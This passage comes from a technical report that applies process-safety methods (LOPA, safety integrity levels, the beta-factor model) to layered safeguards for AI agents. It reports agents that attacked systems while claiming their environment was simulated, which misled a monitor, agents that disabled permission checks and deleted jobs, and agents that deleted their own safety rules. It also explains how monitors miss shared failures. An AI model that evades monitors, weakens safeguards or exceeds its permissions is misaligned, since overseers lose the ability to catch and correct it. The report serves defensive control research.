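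Irreversible effects also shorten the best interval between reviews. If a contaminated run has a 1% chance per hour of causing an irreversible loss of \$50,000, this adds \$500 to the expected hourly cost of a hidden error, and the best interval falls to about two hours. Requiring approval just before the irreversible action may be cheaper than reviewing that often. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checks where they can still change the outcome, since a rejection may come too late if the agent keeps working while it waits for a decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies report how long staff take to review and fix problems that monitors have flagged.

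### Lessons from checkpoints and user studies

The square-root formula comes from work on large computers, where $C$ is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and a failure wastes the work done since the last one. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, extended it to errors that stay hidden for a random time. They proved that this delay does not change the best checkpoint interval if the computer keeps every checkpoint. If it keeps only the last few, an error may have contaminated all of them by the time anyone detects it.

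In one example from Aupy and colleagues, a ten-day job kept three checkpoints and saved a new one about every 100 minutes. The chance of having no error-free checkpoint left was about 0.04%. Making each save ten times faster reduced the best interval to less than 35 minutes, so the three checkpoints covered a much shorter period and the risk rose to about 50%. A company that saves its agent's state more often should therefore keep more checkpoints. Aupy and colleagues remove this risk by verifying the state just before saving it, but that requires a check that never misses an error, and agents have no such check.

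Evidence on agents supports adjusting the interval to the condition of the run. *Cadence* reports that coding agents in troubled runs solved 23.9% of tasks when a monitor inspected their work every 3 steps, but only 14.2% when it inspected every 15 steps. In healthy runs, they solved at least 88% at every interval. Inspecting every 15 steps used about 30% fewer tokens than every 3 steps in both groups, so frequent inspection of healthy runs used more tokens for little benefit.

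*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models the same trade-off in terms of a user's time. When a check reveals a mistake, the user has to search the steps since the last check, explain the correction and wait for the agent to redo the work. The paper's program uses the chance of a mistake at each step to choose when to ask for a check. In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, this reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. The test did not include equally spaced checks, so it doesn't show how much choosing the timing helped.

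Late reviews can also make an error harder to locate. In an earlier study, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise an agent playing a cooking game. Three saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, because the agent had kept going and they expected it to correct itself.

Agents can also check their own work, but they may do so less over time. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), agents checked their work in 83% of their first ten tasks and 68% of the later ten. Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next one wrong (odds ratio 0.82 per standard deviation of checking). However, wrong or missing answers fell slightly, from 31% to 29%, as checking declined, so more checking may have been a sign of a careful agent rather than the cause of its better answers.

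### Two ways to price human oversight

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, calculate which individual decisions a company should give to people. If a case involves $N$ decisions on average, of which people make $N_H$, and the agent makes $N_E$ mistakes on its own, the average cost of a case is

$$c_A N + (c_H - c_A)N_H + \ell N_E.$$

Here $c_A$ and $c_H$ are the costs of a decision by the agent and by a person, and $\ell$ is the cost of a mistake. A decision goes to a person if similar situations are rare in past records, if the next action in those situations varied too much, or if too much money is at stake.

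Pal and Bhattacharya tested this on a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases. A simulated agent learned the most common next action in each situation from the first 80% of cases and applied it to the rest. The researchers counted an action as correct if it matched the record, and assumed that people were always right.

| Limit on variation in past actions | Human decisions per case | Cases with no mistake by the agent |
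|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| Medium | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| Loose | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Compared with the loose limit, the strict limit prevents mistakes in about 10% of cases. If a human decision costs \$5 more than an automatic one, the strict limit costs \$5.60 more per case, which is worth the money if a case with a mistake costs more than about \$54. The real benefit could be smaller, because some of the agent's actions may have been acceptable alternatives to those in the record, and real reviewers make mistakes.

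Srivastava and Sah instead choose one level of automation, $A$, for the whole system. They add the costs of automation and human oversight to the expected loss from failures, then find the level at which the savings from slightly more automation would equal the added expected harm. Their method accounts for severity, so a system that can cause larger losses should have less automation. But they don't estimate the cost curves or how harm changes with automation, so a company can't yet use their work to calculate its best level.

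Their definition of $A$ also makes more frequent reviews of autonomous agents appear to have no benefit. $A$ is the highest of three scores, which measure how much the system decides alone, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures. A system that makes its own decisions gets the maximum score of 1 on the first, so detecting failures faster doesn't change $A$.

Pal and Bhattacharya's formula is easier to apply because many companies already have the necessary records. However, it assigns the same cost to a mistake corrected at once and one that stays hidden for days. A company could fix this by setting $\ell$ to the hourly cost of a hidden error times the average time until a review finds it. With the invented costs and five-hour interval from the earlier example, $\ell$ would be \$100 per hour × 2.5 hours, or \$250 per mistake, which is enough to make the strict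 limit the cheapest of the three.

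## How many independent safeguards are needed

Monitors miss some dangerous actions and reviewers overlook some errors, so a company that wants a very low accident risk has to combine several safeguards. Engineers at chemical plants face the same problem and have a standard method for working out how many safeguards a plant needs and which ones count.

### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers traces the method's spread to a book its safety centre published in 2001. An analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and lists the safeguards that could stop it. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand to get the expected frequency of the accident. If this is higher than the company tolerates,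 the plant needs another safeguard.

Suppose the gauge on a petrol tank sticks once in ten years. An operator who hears a separate alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100. Multiplying these rates gives about one overflow in 10,000 years. AIChE's *LOPA* explains that the inputs are order-of-magnitude estimates. *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* adds that the multiplication is valid only if the analyst follows rigid rules about what counts as a layer of protection.

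The UK's Process Safety Leadership Group set out such rules in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, after petrol from an overflowing tank exploded at the Buncefield depot in 2005. A layer must be effective, independent and auditable:

- An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from any other layer. An alarm alone is not a layer, because somebody still has to close the valve.
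- An independent layer shares no component with another layer or with the initiating event. If an operator caused the danger by failing to stop the pump, the analyst may be unable to count on the same operator to respond to the alarm.
- An auditable layer allows people to check that it still works, if necessary with a realistic test. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* (2014) warns that companies often ignore this requirement until someone has to do the audit.

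Even for a valid layer, an analyst may be able to assume only a limited reduction in risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003) allows an analyst to assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by up to a factor of ten, provided the operator has a written procedure, training and enough time to respond. The analyst can claim a larger reduction only if the plant also builds the whole alarm system to the IEC's standard for safety equipment.

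For automatic protection, the general standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. PR electronics, which makes industrial electronics, gives their limits.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
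| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Engineers rate protection that a plant rarely needs by its probability of failure on demand, and protection in frequent or continuous use by its failures per hour (Intertek, 2026). IEC 61508 sets the boundary at one demand a year. A safety integrity level describes only how reliably a device does its job. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* lists the definition of that job as a separate requirement.

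### From a tolerated risk to a number of layers

Suppose that an agent's safeguards form $n$ layers, each of which fails to stop a hazardous event with probability $p$. (The letter $p$ no longer stands for the chance that a review finds an error.) If the layers fail independently, an event gets past all of them with probability $p^n$. The expected number of accidents in a run of $T$ hours is then $\lambda T p^n$, which is almost the same as the chance of at least one accident when both are small. To keep this chance at or below a tolerated value $\varepsilon$, the company needs $\lambda T p^n \le \varepsilon$. Taking logarithms and solving for $n$ gives

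$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\lambda T/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

In the running example, hazardous events arrive at $\lambda = 0.02$ per hour. If the company tolerates an accident in one run out of 10,000, then $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. A 100-hour run has two hazardous events on average, so the layers together may let through only one event in 20,000. Four layers with $p = 0.1$ would let through one in 10,000, which is too many, so the company needs five.

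| Length of run | Hazardous events expected | Layers if $p = 0.01$ | Layers if $p = 0.1$ | Layers if $p = 0.2$ | Layers if $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.02 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 hours | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| 1,000 hours | 20 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| 10,000 hours | 200 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 21 |

The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the run's length, provided the layers fail independently. A run ten times as long has ten times as many hazardous events, and one more layer with $p = 0.1$ stops nine-tenths of them. Because the number of layers changes so slowly with length, even a one-hour run needs three.

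Fewer layers are enough if each is more reliable. For the 100-hour run, four layers are enough if each has $p \le 0.084$, three if each has $p \le 0.037$, and two if each has $p \le 0.007$.

Safety engineers would get the same requirement by starting from the tolerated accident rate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* divides that rate by the rate of demands, which are the events a safeguard must stop, to get the necessary probability of failure on demand. Here the tolerated rate is one accident per million hours and the agent causes a hazardous event every 50 hours, or 0.02 per hour, so the probability is 0.00005. A single device that met this requirement would be at safety integrity level 4, the highest. But the agent makes far more than one demand a year, so the limits per hour apply instead, and one failure per million hours is on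 the border between levels 1 and 2. The limits per hour suit a device that works every time until it breaks. A language model used as a monitor also misses events when nothing is broken, so a safety integrity level would be a poor measure of its reliability.

A company also has to count the layers separately for each kind of accident, as LOPA does. Suppose one hazardous event in ten is a leaked password, and two of the five layers are backups, which cannot undo a leak. A 100-hour run then has 0.2 leaks on average, and the other three layers together let through one leak in 1,000. The chance of an accident from leaks alone is 0.02%, twice what the company tolerates for all accidents.

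### Missed events and silent downtime

A safeguard can fail because it misses an event while working normally, or because it isn't working at all. If it is off for a fraction $u$ of the time and misses a fraction $m$ of events while on, then

$$p = u + (1-u)\,m.$$

How long a failed safeguard stays off depends on whether anyone notices. AIChE distinguishes revealed failures, which become apparent almost immediately, from latent ones, which can stay hidden while the plant keeps running. A monitor crash is revealed if the agent has to wait for the monitor, but it can stay latent until the next test if the agent carries on without it.

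Suppose that a safeguard works for $M$ hours on average before it silently fails, and that someone tests it every $\tau$ hours and repairs it at once. If $\tau$ is much shorter than $M$, the safeguard fails between two tests with probability of about $\tau/M$. Like a hidden error between two reviews, the failure then lasts for half the interval on average, or $\tau/2$ hours. The average share of time it is off is therefore

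$$u \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\tau}{M}\cdot\frac{\tau}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2M}.$$

If a safeguard is tested every 200 hours and runs for 2,000 hours on average before failing, it is off 5% of the time. If it also misses 5% of events while on, $p$ is 0.0975, close to the 0.1 in the example. A company that measured only the events missed while the safeguard was on would estimate $p$ at 0.05, about half its actual value.

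The approximation overstates downtime when tests are rare, so the next table uses the exact formula, $u = 1 - \frac{M}{\tau}(1 - e^{-\tau/M})$. The table assumes that all layers are alike.

| Hours between tests | Time silently off | Resulting $p$ | Layers for a 100-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 4 |
| 200 | 4.8% | 0.10 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 37% | 0.40 | 11 |
| 8,000 | 75% | 0.77 | 38 |

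Testing the existing safeguards every 20 hours instead of every 200 reduces the number needed by one, and is probably cheaper than building another. The tests should be staggered. Each safeguard is most likely to be off just before its test, so testing all five at the same time makes the accident risk nearly twice what the formula predicts.

A test also has to detect the failures that matter. PR electronics lists test coverage, the share of failures that a test can reveal, among the main variables in such calculations. If the test every 200 hours misses one failure in ten, the missed failures accumulate, and the safeguard is off for about 21% of its first 8,000 hours instead of 5%. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) lists such failures as "test independent failures", separately from the probability of failure on demand. For an agent's monitor, an incomplete test would be an obviously forbidden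 command. Blocking it shows that the monitor is running, but not that it would recognise data theft disguised as routine work.

The first layer faces about 175 hazardous events in a year of continuous running, so real events can test it. At $p = 0.1$, however, only about one event every six years reaches the fourth layer. The company would have almost no real events from which to learn whether that layer works, so it has to rely on deliberate tests.

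### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic has described a long silent failure of this kind. Its classifiers are meant to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. But according to its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models on these platforms. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never received the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged.

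These classifiers guard against people misusing a model, but a monitor of an agent's own actions could fail in the same way. The downtime formula would not have predicted the failure, because it assumes that a safeguard works at first and breaks later, and these classifiers had never worked on the feedback platforms. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a 61508 Association workshop, applies such formulas to random hardware failures, and a wrong setting is not a random failure. A test on the first day would have found the wrong setting. Even if the setting had changed later, a weekly test would have limited the gap to about 2.8 million exchanges.

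The absence of alarms was also a sign of a possible problem. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from other exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful had potential for both good and harmful uses.

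Excluding Anthropic's own teams, that is 440 flagged conversations in eleven months, or about 1.3 a day. If the original classifiers would have flagged the same conversations, and if these were spread evenly, the chance of a week without flags was about one in 10,000. Anyone comparing the expected and actual numbers of flags could have suspected a fault within days.

The case also shows that several planned layers can provide very little protection in one place. In October 2024, Anthropic updated the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a plan for four layers: access controls, classifiers that act immediately, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. On the feedback platforms, outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out people who posed a weapons risk. The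 same setting disabled both the immediate blocking and the record that later review needed. Under the rules for fuel depots, two safeguards that share a switch do not count as separate safeguards.

Anthropic concluded that similar undiscovered failures were now more likely to exist. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the case, recommends keeping logging on when blocking is off and regularly sending known violations through each safeguard. If one gets through, the company should treat that safeguard as down.

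### What each extra layer costs

More layers mean more false alarms. If each layer wrongly stops the agent once every 500 hours on average, a 100-hour run has an 82% chance of finishing without a false alarm with one layer, and a 37% chance with five. A 1,000-hour run with six layers would average 12 false alarms, so it would almost never finish if each one ended the run. The number of layers needed grows slowly with the length of the run, so the number of false alarms grows slightly faster than the length.

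Checks also take time. *SafetyDrift* reports 0.59 seconds per check in its tests. At that rate, running five checks one after another at every step would add more than eight hours to a 10,000-step run. Running them in parallel would cut the delay to that of one check per step but would need just as much computing.

Companies can filter out false alarms, but the filter also removes real ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) summarises how Anthropic filters alarms when monitoring its own staff's use of agents. A second stage cuts the number of false alarms about 185-fold, and researchers then read around 50 trajectories a week. In two cases, the second stage also discarded most of the correct alarms. If a monitor detects 90% of dangerous actions and a filter discards half of its correct alarms, the probability of missing a dangerous action, $p$, rises from 0.1 to 0.55. A filter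 therefore doesn't count as an extra layer, because it can only cancel alarms and can't stop an event that the other layers missed.

### Which agent safeguards would count

Applying the fuel-depot rules to agents excludes several common safeguards and attaches conditions to the rest.

| Safeguard | Would it count as a separate layer? |
|---|---|
| Instructions, self-checks and safe stops | No, because they rely on the agent that causes the danger |
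| Sandbox or read-only password | Yes, for the actions it blocks, if the agent cannot change it |
| Monitor that approves each command | Yes, if the agent has to wait when the monitor is down |
| Monitor that reads logs | Only together with someone who can respond before the harm occurs |
| Approval by a person | Only if tests show that the person rejects dangerous requests |
| Backup | Yes, for deletions, if the agent cannot reach it |

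Instructions and safe stops are valuable, but they reduce $\lambda$, so they should not also count as layers. A second monitor built on the same language model as the first should count as another layer only if there is evidence that the two don't miss the same events.

Some of the safeguards that qualify are weak. Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% of real dangerous actions, so it reduces risk by a factor of about six, compared with ten for a layer with $p = 0.1$. The paid testers did much worse, rejecting only 13.6% of dangerous commands. About 16 independent approvals of that quality would be needed to equal one layer with $p = 0.1$.

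A monitor is further limited by how much it reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that, in Anthropic's internal traffic, one monitor reads 25% of potentially high-impact tool calls made through the most common coding agents and 0.2% of most other traffic involving tools. Even a perfect monitor that reads a quarter of all actions has a $p$ of at least 0.75, so it would take eight independent ones to match a single layer with $p = 0.1$.

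In one incident that ai.rud.is describes, an agent at Anthropic started other agents with their permission checks switched off. The monitors did not cover any of these agents. One deleted many computing jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm it. For that run, neither the permission checks nor the monitors would have counted as layers of protection.

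Suppose a company has four safeguards that qualify: restricted permissions ($p = 0.1$), an approving monitor ($p = 0.17$), a log monitor combined with an on-call engineer ($p = 0.5$), and backups combined with delayed payments ($p = 0.1$). If they are independent and each works against every kind of event, they let through 0.085% of hazardous events. At 0.02 events per hour, a 100-hour run would have a 0.17% chance of an accident, 17 times what the company tolerates. To stay within its limit, the company could shorten the run to just under six hours or reduce hazardous events from one every 50 hours to one every 850.

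## When safeguards fail for the same reason

Five safeguards that each miss a tenth of hazardous events are enough for a 100-hour run only if they fail independently. If one wrong setting or misleading sentence can defeat all five, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the true accident risk may be a thousand times higher than a calculation assuming independence suggests.

### The beta-factor model

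Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply to AI systems that check other AI systems. Suppose that each of $n$ layers fails to stop a hazardous event with probability $p$, and that a share $\beta$ of these failures has a cause that defeats every layer at once. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the steepness of METR's curve.) The common cause then lets an event through with probability $\beta p$. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own with probability $(1-\beta)p$, and all of them do so on the same event with probability $[(1-\beta)p]^n$. Adding the two gives

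$$P(\text{all } n \text{ fail}) \approx \beta p + \bigl[(1-\beta)\,p\bigr]^n.$$

The table shows the chance of an accident in a 100-hour run with two expected hazardous events and $p = 0.1$.

| Layers | Independent ($\beta = 0$) | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
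| 20 | practically 0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, one hazardous event in 100 gets past any number of layers, so 20 layers leave the same 2% risk as five. For the company in the example to stay within its limit of one event in 20,000, no more than one in 2,000 of each layer's failures could have a common cause. *SAGE* (2026) proves a similar limit for the guardrails of generative AI, where adding layers cannot guarantee a joint failure rate below the probability of the common cause.

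Once there are enough layers, only a lower $\beta$ or $p$ reduces the risk further. Adding one safeguard that shares no causes of failure with the others can reduce risk more than adding any number that do. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, this is true whenever the independent safeguard's miss rate is below $\beta$. They assume a $\beta$ of 0.9 for a reviewer from the same model family as the agent it checks, so a single independent reviewer that missed 80% of the agent's mistakes would still let fewer through than an unlimited number of reviewers from the agent's own family. The real gain depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

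### Events that are hard for every monitor

Safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts, because some dangerous actions are hard for anyone to recognise. Suppose every monitor catches all the easy 80% of dangerous actions and half of the hard 20%. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Five independent monitors would all miss 0.001% of dangerous actions, but these five all miss $0.2 \times 0.5^5$, or 0.6%. More monitors still help, unlike in the beta-factor model, but each one only halves the risk. The company would need 12 of them instead of five to stay within its limit.

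Software engineers found this pattern in 1986, when Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 23 models and three programming languages. They then used a million random inputs to test the 48 programs that had passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

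Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Programs written by different agents in different languages contained this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been 173. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

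### How often language models make the same mistakes

Research on AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, gives the most direct measurements. The usual statistic is the correlation $\rho$ between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always wrong together. A panel of $n$ judges then carries as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

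independent ones. However large the panel, this number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online products, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten judges to choose the better of two answers.

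| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Maximum for any panel size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 (implied) | 3.5 | 4.9 |

These numbers describe majority votes, which can go wrong when most judges are wrong, whereas a dangerous action gets past a chain of safeguards only if every safeguard misses it. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, while the best judge alone was wrong on 28%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, which was wrong on 9.5% of questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. In both tests, the best model was wrong five to six times as often as all the models were wrong at once. If the judges' errors had been independent,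 all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of Kohli's 1,000 items.

Kohli's figures also show a weakness of the beta-factor model. His judges were wrong 32% of the time on average, and at that error rate a correlation of 0.39 between pairs corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.5. The model therefore predicts that all nine judges are wrong on about 16% of items, three times the actual share. It overestimates because it treats every shared mistake as common to all nine judges, when often only two or three share it. A company that measured $\beta$ on two monitors could therefore overestimate how often five monitors would all fail together.

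Choosing models from different companies probably helps, but less than one might hope. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Two monitors that each miss a share $p$ of dangerous actions both miss

$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

of them. If the correlations from *SynthAVE* applied to monitors with $p = 0.1$, a second monitor from the same family would miss about 58% of the actions that got past the first. One from another family would miss about 41%, and an independent one 10%.

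*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that, as expected, judges from the same family made more similar errors than judges from different families on one set of questions, but on another their errors were slightly less similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

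More accurate models also had more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models when each was compared only with models from other developers. If the trend continues, better monitors may have a lower $p$ but a higher $\beta$, so the chance that they all miss an action would fall more slowly than the miss rate of each. Both studies used models that are now old, and none of the studies of judges measured whether monitors miss the same dangerous actions by agents. Their correlations are more useful as evidence that failures aren't independent than as estimates of $\beta$ for a particular set of safeguards.

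### When the monitor reads what the agent wrote

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if one kind of model writes, defends and tests a piece of software, a flaw it overlooks at one stage may get past the others too. The danger is greater if the model also judges its work in the same conversation where it did the work.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) separated the effect of using the same model from the effect of sharing a conversation. Ten models rated the safety or correctness of the same actions, either in a new conversation or in the one that contained the action. They often gave more favourable ratings when continuing the conversation, especially to actions they had just produced. In one test, continuing the conversation made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious hidden instruction. Telling a model in a new conversation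 that it had written the code made little difference.

The bias also made ratings less informative. Models scored a working program above a faulty one 99% of the time when they rated the code in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when they rated it in the same response that produced it. Letting the models reason more did not consistently help. A company can remove much of this common cause by running the monitor in a new conversation, even if it has only one model available. It should also test the monitor on actions the model has just produced, because Khullar and colleagues found that tests on prepared examples can hide the bias.

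A new conversation is not enough if it includes the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested this by replaying recorded runs from three of the four incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. Anthropic wanted to know which monitors would have caught the behaviour, because the exercises had run without its usual safeguards.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
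| Live monitors that block sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% | Not reported | Probably missed it |

Anthropic says its live blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but it built them recently for sandbox escapes, so their reliability here may be weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar danger. Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. It blocked few actions by the research model, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

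The offline monitor, which reads runs afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor treated this as true and classed the actions as permitted. The agent and its monitor failed for the same reason, even though the monitor used a different model, Opus 4.8. When the agent's reasoning was removed from the monitor's input, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

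Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem, because the offline monitor caught the research model only by reading its reasoning, which identified the harm. Two offline monitors, one with access to the reasoning and one without, would together probably have flagged all three incidents. They would give the company different kinds of evidence even if both used the same language model. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often both monitors would fail together.

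Anthropic also replayed the runs through its cybersecurity classifiers, which normally stop users from misusing its models. The classifiers would have blocked all three runs almost at the start, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would also block legitimate exercises, so this result doesn't show that they can distinguish a real target from a fictional one.

### Shared infrastructure and agents that weaken safeguards

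Safeguards that use different models can still depend on the same server, password or setting. At Anthropic, one setting switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous conversations. Before the attack on Hugging Face, many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared one login for the internal software service that agents used to reach the internet, so the isolation of all those sandboxes depended on that service.

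OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls that prevent, detect and limit harm. It now places one layer of network isolation around each high-risk sandbox and a separate one around the wider group of computers. It is also restricting or replacing shared services so that they can't be used to bypass both layers.

OpenAI argues that agents would have to get past all such controls simultaneously. This is true only if somebody notices and repairs each control that fails. Otherwise, agents that work for days can defeat the controls one after another. The beta-factor model assumes that every layer is in the same state as when the company tested it. If each of five independent layers missed an event with probability $p = 0.1$, and an agent disabled one early in a run and nobody restored it, later events would get through ten times as often.

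An agent can also be the common cause. If it can change its own permissions, the monitor's settings or the logs, a single action may weaken several safeguards. The agent may do this without intending harm, simply to finish a blocked task. If such an action precedes one hazardous event in 1,000, the safeguards that the agent can reach will let through at least 0.1% of hazardous events, 20 times what the company in the example can accept.

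Tests based on accidental breakdowns would underestimate this risk, because sensors fail at random, while an agent that keeps looking for another way to do its task is more likely to find any gap. At least some safeguards therefore have to be out of the agent's reach. OpenAI's new controls are meant to stop agents' programs from changing their own network boundaries, and the company uses automated probes to check that the controls still work.

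### Safeguards that disappear unnoticed

When safeguards overlap, a company can lose one without seeing more accidents. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studies this in agents that improve their own harness, including the written instructions the model receives. Such an agent proposes a change, an automatic check compares the old and new versions on a batch of tasks, and the agent keeps the change if the new version does better.

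In one of the study's two settings, an assistant kept notes that sometimes contained another user's login details. Four written rules were meant to stop it from using them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of two rules was enough by itself: labelling each login with its owner's name, or checking it against the user's own details. Deleting rules caused new harm in 1.6% of risky tasks when the remaining rules gave enough protection, and in 42% when they didn't. A test with four risky tasks would detect harm from a deletion that left enough protection about 6% of the time.

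In one series of changes, the check examined every risky task in its batches and still allowed the agent to delete three safeguards. The final version misused logins in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. The weaker model relied mainly on the labels with owners' names, so the rules that had been enough for DeepSeek did not protect it. Changing the model weakened all the remaining rules at once, which So and colleagues compare to a common-cause failure.

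A stricter statistical test helped only in some cases. Five of six series ended without adequate protection when the check accepted any apparent improvement, and none did when it required a statistically significant one. But safeguards sometimes make tasks harder, and deleting those is a real improvement by the check's standard. Larger batches then make deletion more likely, because smaller gains become detectable. When one safeguard in a simulated computer service reduced task success by 15 percentage points, all six series ended protected with batches of 20 tasks, but none did with batches of 40.

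So and colleagues tested two remedies. One prevents the agent from changing its safety rules. The other switches off each safeguard in turn and accepts a change only if the remaining ones still prevent harm. With Qwen3-30B, versions that had passed this test misused logins in 4% of runs, compared with 21% for versions that had passed only a large test of their current behaviour.

The researchers deliberately made most agents propose deletions, so the results don't show how often safeguards disappear in practice. The two Qwen models also solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, and two more capable models caused much less harm. Written rules would not count as separate layers, but separate layers can disappear too. If a read-only password blocks every deletion, a company can lose its backups without any change in its accident record, and will discover the loss only after the password fails.

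### What a chain of layers leaves out

Some safety researchers object to calculating risk from a chain of layers at all. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to failed parts, miss dangers that arise while every part works as designed. For example, a company could lose control of its agents gradually, with no single event that starts the chain. They also reject numerical models of loss of control, because there is no standard way to break it into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no reliable test of how AI models are inclined to behave.

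They instead studied an imaginary AI company whose coding agents change its own software, using public documents from real companies. One of their methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), represents the company as people and programs that give commands and receive feedback, then asks how each command could be unsafe. A correct order to stop an agent can come too late, for example, because the alert waited in a queue or staff needed approval. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ordinary variations in work that become dangerous in combination. It identified four patterns:

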